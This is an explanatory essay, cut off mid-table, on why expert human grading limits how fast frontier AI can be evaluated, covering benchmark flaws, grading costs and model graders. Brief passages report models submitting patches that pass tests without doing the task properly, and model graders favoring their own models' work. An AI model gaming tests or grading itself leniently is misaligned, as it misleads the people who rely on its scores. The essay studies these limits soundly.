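# Expert human grading as a limit on the pace of evaluating frontier AI

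## Why do some AI capabilities need human experts to grade them?

Evaluating an AI model means giving it tasks and scoring the results. Some of this scoring can be automated. If the task is to fix a bug in a program, a computer can run tests on the repaired code and report a pass or a fail, often within seconds. Other tasks produce work that somebody has to read. In *GDPval*, Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2025) asked professionals to compare reports, spreadsheets and similar documents from AI models with ones from people in the same occupation. Each comparison took over an hour on average.

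The difference matters most for frontier models, the most capable AI models at a given time, because developers and governments want to know quickly what each new one can do. An automatic verifier is a program that decides whether an answer is right, like the tests for the bug. In expert grading, a person qualified in the task's field scores the output instead. An expert label is one expert's verdict on one output, and researchers treat it as the standard when they check cheaper grades. A task is unverifiable when no automatic verifier captures what makes an answer good. The word slightly overstates the problem, since a tax lawyer can usually tell a sound memo from a bad one even though no program can.

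The difficulty of a task doesn't determine whether its answer can be verified. Epoch AI's *RIP Classic Reasoning Benchmarks. What's Next?* (2026) gives the example of FrontierMath: Open Problems, a set of mathematics problems that people have tried and failed to solve, but whose proposed solutions can be evaluated by a program. The same essay argues that the old kind of benchmark, a fixed set of tasks for comparing models, is no longer useful. Models now score near the top on text-only questions that are easy to grade and that experts can answer within hours. One of several ways forward is to accept outputs that are hard to grade, which takes more time and money.

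### What answer keys, test suites and proof checkers leave out

The simplest automatic verifier is a program that compares the model's answers with an answer key. This works well for multiple choice and numbers, but it is fragile for free text because a correct answer in unexpected words or formatting may not match. Dev, Paskov and colleagues (2026) criticize string matching for this in *Simpler Is Better for Autograders*, though they acknowledge that expert graders, their gold standard, are expensive and slow.

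Checking only the final answer also doesn't show how the model reached it. *GRACE* (2026), a benchmark that scores reasoning step by step, covers tasks where the model must reason from a supplied text. Among the chains of reasoning with at least one step unfaithful to that text, 49.5% still ended in the correct answer. In some cases the model had ignored the text and used memorized knowledge that happened to agree with the key. In others it made a mistake and then corrected it, which seems much less worrying. Mathematics has a similar problem. *Not All Proofs Are Equal* (2026), which compares models on the quality of their proofs, found that filtering for correct final answers removed only some of the incorrect proofs, because some solutions reached the right answer without justifying it.

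A test suite grades an answer by running it rather than comparing it with an answer key. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes the best-known example, SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 problems from open-source Python projects. The model sees a report of a problem and the code from before it was fixed, but not the tests. Some tests fail on the old code and should pass once the problem is fixed. Others already pass and should keep passing, to catch a patch that breaks something else. The model gets credit only if every test passes.

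The tests come from the original human fix, so they can reject a different fix that is just as good. In one problem, the tests import a function called `get_annotation`, a name that doesn't appear in the problem description, so a patch that solves the problem under any other name fails. OpenAI had at least six experienced engineers review each of 138 problems that its o3 model did not consistently solve, and they found serious flaws in the tests or descriptions of 59.4%. The rate for the whole benchmark may differ, since OpenAI picked problems that a model had struggled with. OpenAI then recommended a successor, SWE-Bench Pro, but withdrew the recommendation after auditing it too. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the successor's tasks are broken. Some of its tests are too strict, and others check so little that an incomplete fix passes.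 Five engineers reviewed each suspect task in that audit, so even automatic grading took a fair amount of expert time.

Even good tests check only what the code does when it runs. *Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan et al., 2026), which presents a benchmark from the coding-agent company Cognition, describes a task in which the model had to send every warning message in a C++ project through one new helper function. For long messages, Claude Opus 4.8 consistently used the helper for the first line but wrote the remaining lines straight to the error stream. The user sees the same text either way, so a test of the output gives the same result for both versions. But if someone later changes where the helper sends its messages, the first line will go to the new place while the rest still goes to the error stream. The benchmark counts this as a reason to reject the patch.

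Programs can do some of this extra checking. Lu and colleagues run the tests the model wrote on the old, broken code, where those tests should fail, and limit which files a patch may change. For qualities like readability, they use a rubric, a list of weighted criteria that an answer meets or fails, and have a model grader (an AI model that scores outputs in place of a person) apply part of it. The project's maintainers, who decide what goes into its code, still had to define what counts as good.

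Formal proof checkers give the most reliable verdicts. Mathematicians rewrite a proof as code, and a program checks it. Lean is the most widely adopted program of this kind, according to the Simons Foundation's *From Trust to Verification* (2026). Freer and Subramanian's *Lecture 14* (2026) describes the design as a small trusted kernel that checks untrusted proofs, so it doesn't matter who or what wrote them. Lean can still have bugs. Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) demonstrates one that let a bogus proof of the theorem pass in stable versions up to 4.33.1. Lean's developers have since patched it.

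Even a bug-free proof checker only verifies that a proof establishes the statement in the code. Someone who knows the field has to judge whether that statement means what the mathematician intended and whether the theorem was worth proving. Most professional work has no formal version that a checker could verify; nobody knows how to write "this legal memo is sound" in Lean, for example.

### What reviewers made of code that had passed its tests

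METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, has twice had people read AI-written code and compared their judgments with the test results.

METR's *Research Update* (2025) tested Claude 3.7 Sonnet as an agent (a model that works through a task by itself, editing files and running commands) on 18 real tasks from two large open-source projects. Its code passed the human contributors' tests 38% of the time. METR's researchers then reviewed 15 submissions and found that none could be merged (accepted into the project's code) as they stood. Only four of the 15 had passed their tests, so the sample is tiny for judging what the tests miss. All four lacked adequate tests of their own, three had poor or missing documentation, and one didn't correctly implement the core of the task. METR estimated, very roughly, that a passing submission needed another 26 minutes of human work, on tasks that had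 taken people 1.3 hours on average.

The follow-up, METR's *Many SWE-bench passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), is a much stronger study. (A PR, or pull request, is a proposed change to a project's code.) Four maintainers from three of the projects in SWE-bench Verified reviewed 296 patches by five models. The main result is based on the 265 that had passed the tests. The maintainers also reviewed 47 patches by human contributors, all of which the projects had originally merged. METR didn't tell them which patches came from people.

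The maintainers accepted only 68% of the human patches. Expert judgment is evidently noisy, and it would be unfair to hold models to a standard that merged human work fails a third of the time. METR therefore divided each model's acceptance rate by 0.68, so a raw rate of 34% becomes 50%. Even after this correction, about half of the patches that passed the tests were not good enough to merge, and the models' scores from maintainers averaged 24 percentage points below their scores from the tests. Some objections concerned style or the project's conventions, but others were more serious because the patch broke other code or didn't resolve the issue.

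METR also expressed the gap in terms of time horizon, which is how long a person takes to do tasks that a model completes successfully half the time. Claude Sonnet 4.5's time horizon was about 50 minutes when graded by the tests and about 8 minutes when graded by the maintainers. Both figures are rough because the tasks in SWE-bench Verified don't vary much in length, but METR considers the difference between them robust.

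There are good reasons to be cautious about the exact share. The models got one attempt and no feedback, whereas a human contributor would normally revise after a review, and METR suspects that better prompting would remove many of the complaints. Claude Sonnet 4.5, the newest model in the study, is more than a year old, and METR had listed no later review of this kind in *Notes*, its running list of shorter studies, by mid-November 2026. The share of today's test-passing code that a maintainer would merge may well be higher, but it can't be determined from this work. Test scores seemed to rise faster than maintainers' scores, by about 10 percentage points a year, but the difference was not statistically significant when METR included only the models that were the best at their release.

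The broader pattern seems to have continued in later models. METR's *Progress Report* (2026), which covers March to June, describes agents completing software projects that would take experts days or weeks and on which progress is easy to verify. The same agents did significantly worse on challenges that required strategic judgment.

### The stages of an expert evaluation

Where a verifier is missing or leaves out too much, somebody has to organize human graders, in six stages. Some of the work can be done in parallel, but the rest must be done one step at a time.

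| Stage | What can run in parallel | What has to wait |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Recruit experts | Interviews with many candidates | Hiring waits for a choice of fields |
| 2. Write the tasks | All the experts can write at once | Each writer must first pass recruitment |
| 3. Check the tasks | Different reviewers take different tasks | Each review waits for the latest draft |
| 4. Run the model | Every task at once, given enough computers | The run waits for finished tasks and a model |
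| 5. Grade the outputs | Many graders, each with different outputs | Grading waits for the model's outputs |
| 6. Settle disagreements | Separate disputes | A dispute needs at least two grades of one output |

Checking happens in stages, one after another. In GDPval, a generalist read each task first, then a specialist in the occupation, and then a third reviewer who went back and forth with the writer until the task was good enough. Graders used pairwise comparison, judging which of two outputs was better or calling a tie. Inter-rater agreement is how often two graders give the same verdict on the same output. When it is low, more cases need a final round of review. In the SWE-Bench Pro audit, OpenAI had its engineers escalate disagreements and low-confidence cases for further review.

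Recruiting experts, writing tasks and checking them can all happen before a model exists, but running the model, grading its answers and settling disputes between graders must be repeated for every new model. An automatic verifier grades by computation and leaves no disputes to settle, which is a large part of its appeal. The early stages must also be repeated eventually, because tasks stop being useful tests. According to OpenAI, frontier models' pass rate on SWE-Bench Pro rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months.

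Occasionally, evaluators can use a grading system that already exists. At the 2025 International Math Olympiad, the official judges graded AI solutions by the same criteria they used for the human contestants. Epoch AI recommends doing this more often, in fields such as law and journalism where people already judge each other's writing.

Expert grading can be measured in three different ways: the total hours experts work, the money spent on those hours and everything else, and the calendar time from start to finish. Patwardhan and colleagues report that a grader's first look at a GDPval task takes an average of 109 minutes and costs an average of $86. The dollar figure is based on median wages, so it is probably too low for such experienced people. At that rate, a hundred gradings would take about 182 expert hours and cost $8,600. One person working 40 hours a week would need four and a half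 weeks. A hundred people could in principle finish in an afternoon, for the same total hours and money, if that many qualified people exist and are free that afternoon. Adding graders doesn't shorten steps that must be done in sequence.

The central question is how far rubrics, model graders and statistics can reduce the expert hours, money and elapsed time needed for a trustworthy grade. A related question is whether judging the results will still happen at human speed if AI comes to do nearly all the other work of AI research.

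## What does it take to find experts and have them write hard tasks?

An evaluation takes expert time before there are any answers to grade, because experts have to write the tasks and other experts have to check that they are sound. Writing the tasks gets harder as models improve, since a question is no use for comparing frontier models if they all answer it correctly, or if they all fail it, at least until one of them solves it.

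### How a hard question gets made

*Benchmarks in Leipzig* (2026) describes a workshop where contributors wrote mathematics questions. Each contributor supplied a question, an answer and a written solution. Five models then tried the question without seeing the answer, and model graders checked their replies against the contributor's answer. A question qualified if at most three of the five models got it right. Many contributors kept revising their questions after they qualified, because of what they saw in the models' replies. In several cases, writing out the solution exposed a mistake in the question.

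The submissions then went through three checks. All the contributors could read each other's questions and solutions, along with the models' answers, and their discussions led to several corrections, some of them major. A language model checked every submission for typos, inconsistencies and faulty reasoning. Finally, the authors rechecked the questions that no model had solved.

That last check matters because discarding the questions models can solve raises the share of flawed questions among those that remain. Suppose experts draft 1,000 questions, and 50 of them have a wrong answer in the key. A model that solves 90% of the sound questions eliminates 855 of them and leaves 95. But all 50 flawed questions survive, because the model's correct answer doesn't match the key. About a third of the remaining questions are now flawed. If the next model solves 95% of the sound questions, just over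 half of those remaining are flawed. These numbers are invented, but in general, the better the model, the more likely it is that a question it fails is flawed.

Independent experts can catch such errors if they have time to work through each question. They had very different amounts of time on three well-known benchmarks.

### GPQA, Humanity's Last Exam and FrontierMath

David Rein and colleagues released GPQA, a set of multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry, in 2023. An expert wrote each question, a second expert in the same field tried it and commented, the writer revised it, and a third expert tried the new version. Three skilled people from other fields then attempted it with full access to the web. People rather than models filtered the questions because the aim was to find ones that specialists get right and outsiders can't answer by looking them up.

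The budget for each question was roughly two hours of work at almost $100 an hour: 30 minutes to write it, 15 minutes for each of the two expert checks and 20 minutes for each of the three outsiders. The outsiders actually spent over 35 minutes each on average, partly because correct answers earned large bonuses. Not counting the lead researcher's salary, the project cost about $120,000, or around $220 for each of the 546 questions in the full collection.

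Up to a quarter of those questions may have been flawed, since the checking experts chose the writer's answer only 65% of the time, or 74% after allowing for cases where they recognized a mistake of their own. The version that most developers report, GPQA Diamond, has only 198 questions. For each one, either both experts agreed with the writer, or one did and the other had made a clear mistake. The budget comes to about $600 for each of those 198 questions, yet Epoch AI later estimated that around 8% of them may still be invalid.

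*Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) was a much larger effort with less checking per question. It has 2,500 questions across dozens of subjects, all with answers that suit automated grading. The organizers rejected any question that current models answered correctly. More than 70,000 attempts produced roughly 13,000 questions that the models got wrong. Graduate-level reviewers gave feedback on these before the organizers and expert reviewers decided which to approve. Contributors competed for $500,000 in prizes, with $5,000 for each of the top 50 questions and $500 for each of the next 500. They could also become coauthors, and the paper's list of names is pages long.

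Reviewers did not have to verify a question's full explanation if that would take more than five minutes. This saved a lot of time at first, but other people have since spent a lot of time finding the errors. In 2025 the research organization FutureHouse estimated that published evidence contradicted 29% of the answers to text-only questions in chemistry and biology. The exam's organizers ran their own check and put the figure at about 18%. *HLE-Verified* (2026) repaired 1,143 questions, or 46% of the exam. For each one, the project collected independent repair proposals, and experts settled on a version, which was then verified again. Some questions needed repair because they were badly posed, not because the answer was wrong. The project mostly left questions in an "uncertain" group if their subject lacked firm standards of correctness.

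FrontierMath, which Epoch AI released in 2024, consists of original mathematics problems whose answers a program can check. A typical problem takes a specialist several hours to solve, and the hardest take days. In a second review of a random sample, about one problem in 20 needed a correction. Epoch AI later added a harder tier. At a weekend meeting in May 2025, about 30 mathematicians tried to write problems for this tier that OpenAI's o4-mini couldn't solve, and each successful problem earned its writer $7,500. They had ten such problems by the end, according to Scientific American.

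| Benchmark | Question writers | Best score at release | Later best score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA (November 2023) | 61 contractors | 39% | About 94% (June 2026) |
| FrontierMath (November 2024) | More than 60 mathematicians | Under 2% | About 40% (December 2025) |
| Humanity's Last Exam (January 2025) | Nearly 1,000 experts | Under 10% | About 38% (February 2026) |

OpenAI's o1 outscored experts with PhDs on GPQA by September 2024, ten months after GPQA's release, and Epoch AI called the benchmark "clearly saturated" in May 2026. If 8% of the Diamond questions really are invalid, a score of 94% is about as high as the test can measure, and higher scores mostly reflect how well a model guesses the question writers' mistakes.

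The other two scores in the last column are old for this field, and today's are probably much higher. *Watson & Holmes* (2026) reported the Humanity's Last Exam score, which was then the highest on the public leaderboard. The FrontierMath score is from OpenAI's GPT-5.2 and excludes the hardest tier.

### Timing people on the same tasks

A score means more when it can be compared with a human result. METR's time horizons depend on such results, which it calls baselines. A baseline is a recorded attempt at a task by a skilled person working under the same conditions as the model.

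Human baselines take many hours of expert time. For RE-Bench, a set of seven tasks in AI research engineering, METR had 61 experts make 71 eight-hour attempts, which comes to 568 hours, or about 81 hours per task. For HCAST, a broader collection of 189 mostly software tasks, METR gathered 563 baselines that took over 1,500 hours in total.

METR estimates how long a task takes from successful attempts only. In its 2025 study of time horizons, 286 of the 558 attempts at tasks from these two collections succeeded, so nearly half didn't contribute to the estimates. For 21 of the study's 169 tasks, METR had to rely on researchers' guesses.

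Longer tasks make all of this worse. Suppose METR wanted three successful baselines for each task and half of all attempts failed. A one-hour task would need about six hours of work. A 40-hour task would need 240 hours, and a hundred such tasks would need 24,000, or about 12 years of full-time work for one person. Hiring more people would help only to a limited extent, because each attempt takes at least a normal working week and most people who are good enough to do the task have jobs. The failure rate would probably also rise, since people have more chances to get stuck or quit over a week.

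The agents that METR tests now complete some software projects that would take an expert weeks. By the time several experts have finished the same project to set a baseline, there may well be a newer model to test.

### The market for experts

GPQA found recruitment difficult as well as expensive. The people with the deepest expertise mostly had good jobs already and weren't looking for extra income, so they had to want to contribute to AI evaluation for its own sake. Since then, an industry has grown up to find experts and sell their time to AI developers. It includes Mercor, Surge AI, Scale AI, Turing, Handshake AI and micro1.

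Mercor pays 30,000 contractors more than $4 million every day, according to The Star's *The work of helping AI destroy work* (2026), which reprints an August article from The New York Times. Slashdot's *A New White-Collar Gig Economy*, citing Bloomberg, put the daily figure at over $1.5 million in November 2025. The newer total averages about $130 a day per contractor, so either most of them work short hours or they earn much less than the widely reported rates.

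Those rates can be very high. PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (2026), citing Bloomberg's October reporting, lists offers of $400 an hour for civil rights attorneys, $170 for specialists in condensed matter physics and up to $120 for software engineers. Surge AI has offered as much as $1,000 an hour to startup CEOs and venture capital partners. Experts now make up 30% of the participants on Prolific, a British platform for data work.

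The pay offered to experts also depends heavily on the platform. *The AI Training Rate Card*, which the job board AITraining.jobs compiles from public listings, included 3,988 open roles with an hourly rate on December 4, 2026. For medicine and nursing, the median advertised rate was $180 an hour at Handshake AI and $37 at Invisible. Across platforms, the median ranged from $20 to $141 for law and from $30 to $110 for software. Some of the difference is because platforms hire in different countries. The advertised rates don't show what people end up earning or how many hours they get.

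Much of the advertised work is producing training data rather than evaluations. Both kinds of work need the same physicists and lawyers, so anyone who wants to test a model independently has to compete for them with the companies that build the models.

Software does much of the screening. Contrary Research, a venture investor's research arm, reports that every candidate at Mercor has a 20-minute video interview with an AI voice agent, which reviews the résumé and asks follow-up questions. Candidates can retake the interview up to three times, and some roles also require written exercises. This process is fast enough to recruit thousands of people, but it seems a weak test of whether someone can write a question that a frontier model will fail.

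Josh Dzieza interviewed more than 30 people who do this kind of work for a feature in The Verge. One assignment is to write "stumpers", requests that make the client's model fail. Projects start and stop without notice, and nearly everyone he spoke with said that demands rose and pay fell as a project continued. A retail expert saw her target time for a stumper fall from eight hours to five and then to three and a half. She switched off the software that monitored her computer and asked two chatbots how to word her request so that they couldn't answer it. Then she asked another chatbot to make the result sound more human. Data companies strictly forbid this because they are selling human expertise. This is only one person's story, but it suggests that paid experts may not write the questions themselves if the deadline is too short.

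### Does each new question have to cost more?

Esposito and Zhang (2026), in *The Benchmark Ceiling*, argue that the problem of writing hard questions will keep getting worse. As models improve, only the hardest questions still separate them. Very few people can write replacements, so each round of replacement costs more than the last. They set this out in a formal model, which starts with what goes into a benchmark score:

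score = true quality + bias + noise ÷ *B*

Here *B* is the benchmark's validity. Halving *B* doubles the noise in the scores. Each question adds to *B* according to its weight in the benchmark, how close its difficulty is to the ability of the best models, and how little it has leaked or become a target for training. A question that is far too easy or far too hard adds almost nothing. If the set of questions is fixed, *B* therefore tends to fall as the questions become too easy for the best models.

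Esposito and Zhang assume that harder questions cost more to write, and that the cost rises at an increasing rate with difficulty. A useful new question has to be about as hard as the best models can handle, so questions become more expensive to write as models improve. They add that whoever pays for a good benchmark gets only part of its benefit, because everyone else can use the results too, so private companies will spend too little on benchmarks. They recommend public funding, secrecy about the questions in use, and openness about how people write and check them.

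The first half of this is hard to dispute, and GPQA is a good example. The accelerating cost, however, is an assumption of the model, not a result. The argument for it is that outstanding evaluators are rare and can't be replaced by many ordinary ones, because even ten thousand ordinary evaluators will mostly produce questions of easy to medium difficulty. That is plausible for research mathematics but less obvious for a field like bookkeeping.

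The evidence comes from micro1, which supplied data on over 1,000 professionals in law, medicine, engineering and finance. On average they earned 15 to 25% more per hour than in their main jobs. This premium was about 28 percentage points higher for the hardest quarter of tasks than for the easiest quarter, after controlling for field, credentials and experience. That difference doesn't show that the price of a useful question rises as models improve, which would take data from several years. There is also a conflict of interest, because micro1 sells the kind of labor that Esposito and Zhang call scarce and undervalued, and it listed Esposito as its chief economist when it published their paper on its website in July 2026.

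Other evidence on pay is mixed. In 2025, $7,500 was on offer for a FrontierMath problem, about 34 times what a GPQA question cost two years earlier, though the two are very different kinds of question. But the workers Dzieza interviewed were being paid less for harder assignments. Esposito and Zhang could reply that these workers are not the rare experts they mean.

A bigger gap is that the model has no term for AI help with writing questions. If better models make question writers faster, the cost of a question at any given difficulty falls over time, perhaps quickly enough to cancel the rise. *VeRA* (2026) tries something like this in mathematics. Its method generates variants of existing questions, together with a program that computes the answers, and experts audit the results. All 220 fresh variants they audited were correct. Of 2,299 harder versions, 1,733 passed the first audit and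 another 454 passed after repairs. The method produces a lot of new material with very little human writing, but experts still have to check it. It also needs a program that can compute the answer, which rules out unverifiable tasks.

Evaluators can also take questions from work that people already do, as GDPval's writers did with their own jobs. *JFinBench* (2026) uses Japan's latest financial certification exams, so the examiners keep supplying new questions. The benchmark's reviewers mainly have to catch copying errors, such as "continued on the next page" ending up in a question. In the terms of Esposito and Zhang's model, new exams deal with leaks but not with difficulty, because each new exam for accountants is still set at the level of accountants.

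The model also puts questions and AI systems on a single scale of difficulty, which doesn't fit how those systems fail. Epoch AI's staff laid out the parts of a piece of IKEA furniture, labeled them, and asked AI systems which step of the instructions first used each part. Top systems scored around 40% in May 2026, on a task that people can probably do in well under half an hour. Finding this weakness didn't take a world-class specialist, and one person can make an interesting benchmark of this kind in a week. AI systems are improving quickly at visual reasoning, so the weakness may not last.

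Plenty of ordinary work is also untested. Mercor's *A benchmark map of the US economy* compares 29 benchmarks of realistic work with the US government's list of 18,797 job tasks, and finds at least five test prompts for only 924 of them. The benchmarks cover many of lawyers' tasks but barely any of legal secretaries' or court clerks'. Mercor has an interest in selling more benchmarks, and it acknowledges that leaving out some benchmarks makes coverage look worse than it is. Still, writing a test of a court clerk's work takes a good court clerk, who is much easier to find than a leading mathematician. Such a test may not separate the best models from each other, but it would show whether they can do the job.

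Costs are most likely to rise where models already match most specialists and no program can check the answer. A model can draft the question, but someone still has to confirm that it is fair and has a defensible answer, and fewer people can do that as the questions get harder.

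## How many expert hours does it take to grade one model?

Evaluators can reuse a set of tasks for many models, but experts have to grade each new model's work. OpenAI's GDPval (Patwardhan et al.) is the best case for estimating how many hours this takes, because it reports both the number of gradings per model and the time they took.

### What a GDPval grader does

OpenAI began with the nine sectors that each contribute more than 5% of US GDP. Within each sector, it chose the occupations with the highest total wages among those that people do mostly on a computer. This gave 44 occupations with 30 tasks each, or 1,320 tasks in all. Experts grade the models on the 220 tasks that OpenAI published, five per occupation.

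The professionals who wrote the tasks had an average of 14 years of experience. Each task consists of a request, usually with reference files, and the expert's own finished work. One request is for a touring band's stage plot, a one-page diagram of where every microphone, amplifier and monitor goes. An average task takes a professional about seven hours. Each task also went through about five human reviews, which nobody has to repeat for a new model.

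To grade a model, someone from the same occupation reads the request and the reference files, ranks two or more pieces of work without being told who or what made them, and explains the choice in detail. The blinding is imperfect, since OpenAI's models often used em dashes, Claude often wrote in the first person, and Grok occasionally gave its name. A model's score is the share of comparisons in which its work beats or ties the human expert's. The best model in the 2025 study, Claude Opus 4.1, scored 47.6%.

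### The hours and the money

Each model did every task three times, and three different people graded each result:

3 outputs × 3 graders × 220 tasks = 1,980 gradings per model

If each grading takes an hour, the total is about 2,000 expert hours, or a year of full-time work for one person. If each takes 109 minutes, as a first grading does, the total is about 3,600 hours. That is probably too high, because graders who already know the request and the files should grade the same task faster. Even the lower total may be too high if graders often ranked several models' work in one sitting.

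At $86 per grading, the total is about $170,000, or only $47 an hour for 3,600 hours of work. GPQA budgeted almost $100 an hour, and at that rate the same work would cost about $360,000.

The experts who wrote the 220 tasks estimate that doing them all by hand takes about 1,500 hours. Grading one model can therefore take longer than doing the work, mainly because each task gets nine gradings. With one output and one grader per task, grading would take only about 400 hours, but a single person's opinion would decide each task, and experts often disagree.

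The 2025 study covered seven models, which makes nearly 14,000 gradings if each model got a full set. The same model also needs new grades when its settings change. When OpenAI prompted GPT-5 to check its files carefully before submitting them, experts had to grade the results to show that its win rate had risen by five percentage points. They graded GPT-5 again on a version of the tasks with vaguer requests, where it did worse.

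### Turning hours into weeks

Running the model adds little to the calendar, since GPT-5 finished a task about 90 times as fast as a professional and the tasks can all run at once. The time for grading depends mostly on how many graders there are and how much each of them works:

weeks = setup + expert hours ÷ (graders × hours per week)

Each occupation needs its own graders, since a nurse can't grade a lawyer's memo. The formula leaves this out, but it means the evaluation takes as long as the slowest occupation. GDPval also needs three different people to grade each output, so the smallest possible panel is 132 people.

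In the table below, each grading takes 109 minutes, each grader works 10 hours a week alongside a regular job, and recruitment and training take three weeks. The last two figures are illustrative assumptions, not OpenAI's.

| Graders per occupation | Graders in total | Gradings per person | Weeks of grading | Weeks including setup |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 132 | 15 | 2.7 | 5.7 |
| 5 | 220 | 9 | 1.6 | 4.6 |
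| 9 | 396 | 5 | 0.9 | 3.9 |
| 45 | 1,980 | 1 | 0.2 | 3.2 |

Tripling the smallest panel saves almost two weeks. Making the tripled panel five times as large saves only about five more days, because by then setup takes up nearly all of the time.

A bigger panel would probably also take longer to set up. GDPval's experts had to pass a video interview, a background check, a training course and a quiz, and OpenAI accepted fewer than 10% of the people who applied to write tasks. If one in ten would-be graders were accepted, a panel of 132 would need about 1,300 applicants, and a panel of 1,980 nearly 20,000.

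Long tasks set another limit, because two people can't easily split a single grading. The longest of the 220 tasks would take an expert an estimated 100 hours. On average, a first grading takes roughly a quarter as long as doing the task. If that held for the longest task, one grading would take about 25 hours, or two and a half weeks at 10 hours a week, however many graders there were. Dropping the long tasks would remove this limit but inflate the models' scores, because the models did best on tasks under two hours and worse as the tasks got longer.

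A developer could avoid most of the delay by keeping a trained panel on call. If 220 graders worked only on this, full time, the average grader would finish in two days, and the longest single grading would take about three. The total expert hours would stay the same, and the developer would probably also have to pay the graders for being available.

### OpenAI's model grader

OpenAI also trained an experimental model grader, based on GPT-5, to make the same comparisons faster and more cheaply. To check it, Patwardhan and colleagues turned each verdict into a number: 1 if the grader preferred the model's work, 0 if the grader preferred the human's, and 0.5 for a tie. If *H* is an expert's verdict and *A* is the model grader's, then

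agreement = 1 − |*H* − *A*|

The model grader's average agreement with experts was 65.7%, compared with 70.8% between two experts. A grader that called every comparison a tie would score at least 50% on this measure, so the model grader's margin over that baseline is at most about three quarters of the experts' margin.

The automated grader also can't grade every task. OpenAI excluded 12 of the 220, for reasons such as that the grader has no internet access and can run only Python. It handles sounds other than speech poorly, and some fonts render differently for it than on a normal computer.

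A more serious problem is that the model grader agreed less with experts about the work of OpenAI's more capable models. This fits earlier evidence that models tend to favor their own answers. It is also inconvenient for OpenAI, which would want to grade its strong new models quickly. Patwardhan and colleagues still recommend human experts and don't consider the model grader a full substitute.

### GDPval without human graders

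OpenAI still uses GDPval in its research. *The demand for frontier intelligence* (2026), which OpenAI published in December, compares progress on the benchmark with how businesses use the models. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Says Business Requests to Frontier Reasoning Models Tripled in Seven Months* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.34 across 19 kinds of department between GPT-5.6's gains on GDPval and the growth in use of frontier models. That is fairly weak, though many things besides capability affect what people use at work.

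Artificial Analysis, a company that benchmarks AI models, runs the same 220 tasks without human graders. In its version, GDPval-AA, each model does each task once as an agent with web search and a computer. A model grader then sees the task, the reference files and the work of two anonymous models, and picks the better work. GPT-5.6 Sol, Gemini 3.8 Flash or Claude Opus 5 grades each comparison, except that Gemini always grades audio and video. The first comparisons cover tasks and opponents evenly. After that, the company mostly pairs models with similar ratings, because comparing a strong model with a weak one adds little information.

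The results become Elo ratings, as in chess. In late November 2026, Artificial Analysis' *GDPval-AA v2.1 Benchmark* ranked Claude Opus 5.5 first at 1866, followed by Meta's Muse Wonder Full at 1857 and Kimi K3.1 Pro at 1856. Claude Fable 5.2 was sixth at 1830. The margins of error are about 25 points either way, so the order at the top is uncertain. The differences are also small in practice. On the usual Elo scale, the 36-point gap between first and sixth place means that Opus would win about 55% of comparisons with Fable.

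These ratings can't be compared with the 47.6% from 2025, because they measure models against each other rather than against professionals. The June 2026 version included the experts' own work as a reference point, at roughly 1000, according to systems-analysis.ru's *GDPval-AA v2*. The current version instead fixes one model, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, at 1600. A rating of 1866 therefore doesn't show how often a professional would prefer the model's work to a colleague's. Artificial Analysis has since dropped GDPval-AA from its main index but still runs the test.

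With this approach, grading a new model takes no expert hours, but the results are useful only if the model graders are accurate. The agreement figures from 2025 are for a different grader and much weaker models. Even among those models, human graders agreed with each other less about the better ones, whose work was harder to tell apart from a person's.

### Calling the experts back for the next model

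*EuroExec* (Arnal, Denfir and colleagues, 2026) used more than 4,000 expert hours to grade six models on European business decisions. Its 47 experts, in finance, marketing, business and product, wrote 413 questions based on cases they had worked on. In one question, a German grocery chain with 2,000 stores is considering a move into Italy, and the model has to write a one-page memo recommending one of three options to the supervisory board.

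Two experts graded every answer. They scored it from 1 to 5 on five qualities, such as reasoning and clarity, and checked it against a list of points that the question's author had written. They also ranked all six models' answers. This took each expert around five hours per question, or 50 minutes per answer:

413 questions × 2 experts × 5 hours = 4,130 hours

That is about 690 hours per model, much less than for GDPval, mostly because each model gets 826 gradings instead of 1,980.

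The work was probably uneven across fields. If the experts in each field shared its questions equally, product experts each spent about 118 hours grading and finance experts 74. At 10 hours a week, grading would take 12 weeks in product and less than eight in finance, so hiring more finance experts wouldn't speed up the result.

Twelve weeks can be long enough for a developer to release a new model. OpenAI released GPT-5.5 in April 2026, GPT-5.6 in July and GPT-6 in early September. EuroExec came out in August with results for GPT-5.5, after GPT-5.6 had been released.

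The best of the six models, Claude Fable 5, solved 56.9% of the questions. An answer counted as solved if it averaged at least 3 out of 5 and covered at least 60% of the points on the list. On a subset of 33 questions, human experts solved 92.4% and Fable 5 solved 39.4%. This comparison somewhat favors the experts, because the people who wrote the human answers had also written the questions and the lists of points, so they knew what the graders would look for.

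Adding a seventh model should in principle take another 690 hours, but the graders would have to reread the other six answers to rank the new one among them. Many of the original graders may also be gone, since they worked part time for a monthly stipend and could leave whenever they liked. New graders would bring their own standards, so a difference in scores might come from the graders rather than the models. Arnal and colleagues expect that as they lose access to these experts, adding newer models will become less and less feasible without repeating the whole study. Repeating it with seven models would take about 4,800 hours.

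A repeat could be much smaller, though. Arnal and colleagues drew random samples of their questions and found that 150 were more than enough to rank the six models. Those 150 questions would have taken about 1,500 hours. But the six models were fairly far apart, and distinguishing two as close as the leaders on GDPval-AA would take many more questions.

A model grader would still be available next year. Arnal and colleagues tried DeepSeek V4-Pro, and its rankings of the answers matched an individual expert's better than two experts' rankings matched each other. They call this an artifact of DeepSeek scoring the best models higher, and the worst models lower, than the experts did. That explanation isn't fully convincing, because stretching the scores doesn't change the order of the answers, and their measure of agreement depends only on that order. DeepSeek's average scores also ranked all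 six models in the same order as the experts' average scores.

Their objection is stronger for measuring how good a model is than for deciding which model is better. Mistral Large, the weakest of the six, covered 37.8% of the points on the lists according to the experts' grading, but 27.2% according to DeepSeek's.

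## How much do expert graders disagree, and what does that cost?

GDPval gets nine gradings for every task partly because experts often disagree about the same piece of work. The more they disagree, the more gradings an evaluation needs. If they disagree about what a good answer is, the average grade may not mean much.

### Raw agreement and kappa

The simplest measure of inter-rater agreement is a plain percentage, or raw agreement, such as GDPval's 71%. Raw agreement can be high for a bad reason, since two graders who pass nearly everything will usually agree even if they grade at random. Cohen's kappa corrects for this. Suppose two doctors grade the same 100 answers:

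| | Doctor B passes | Doctor B fails |
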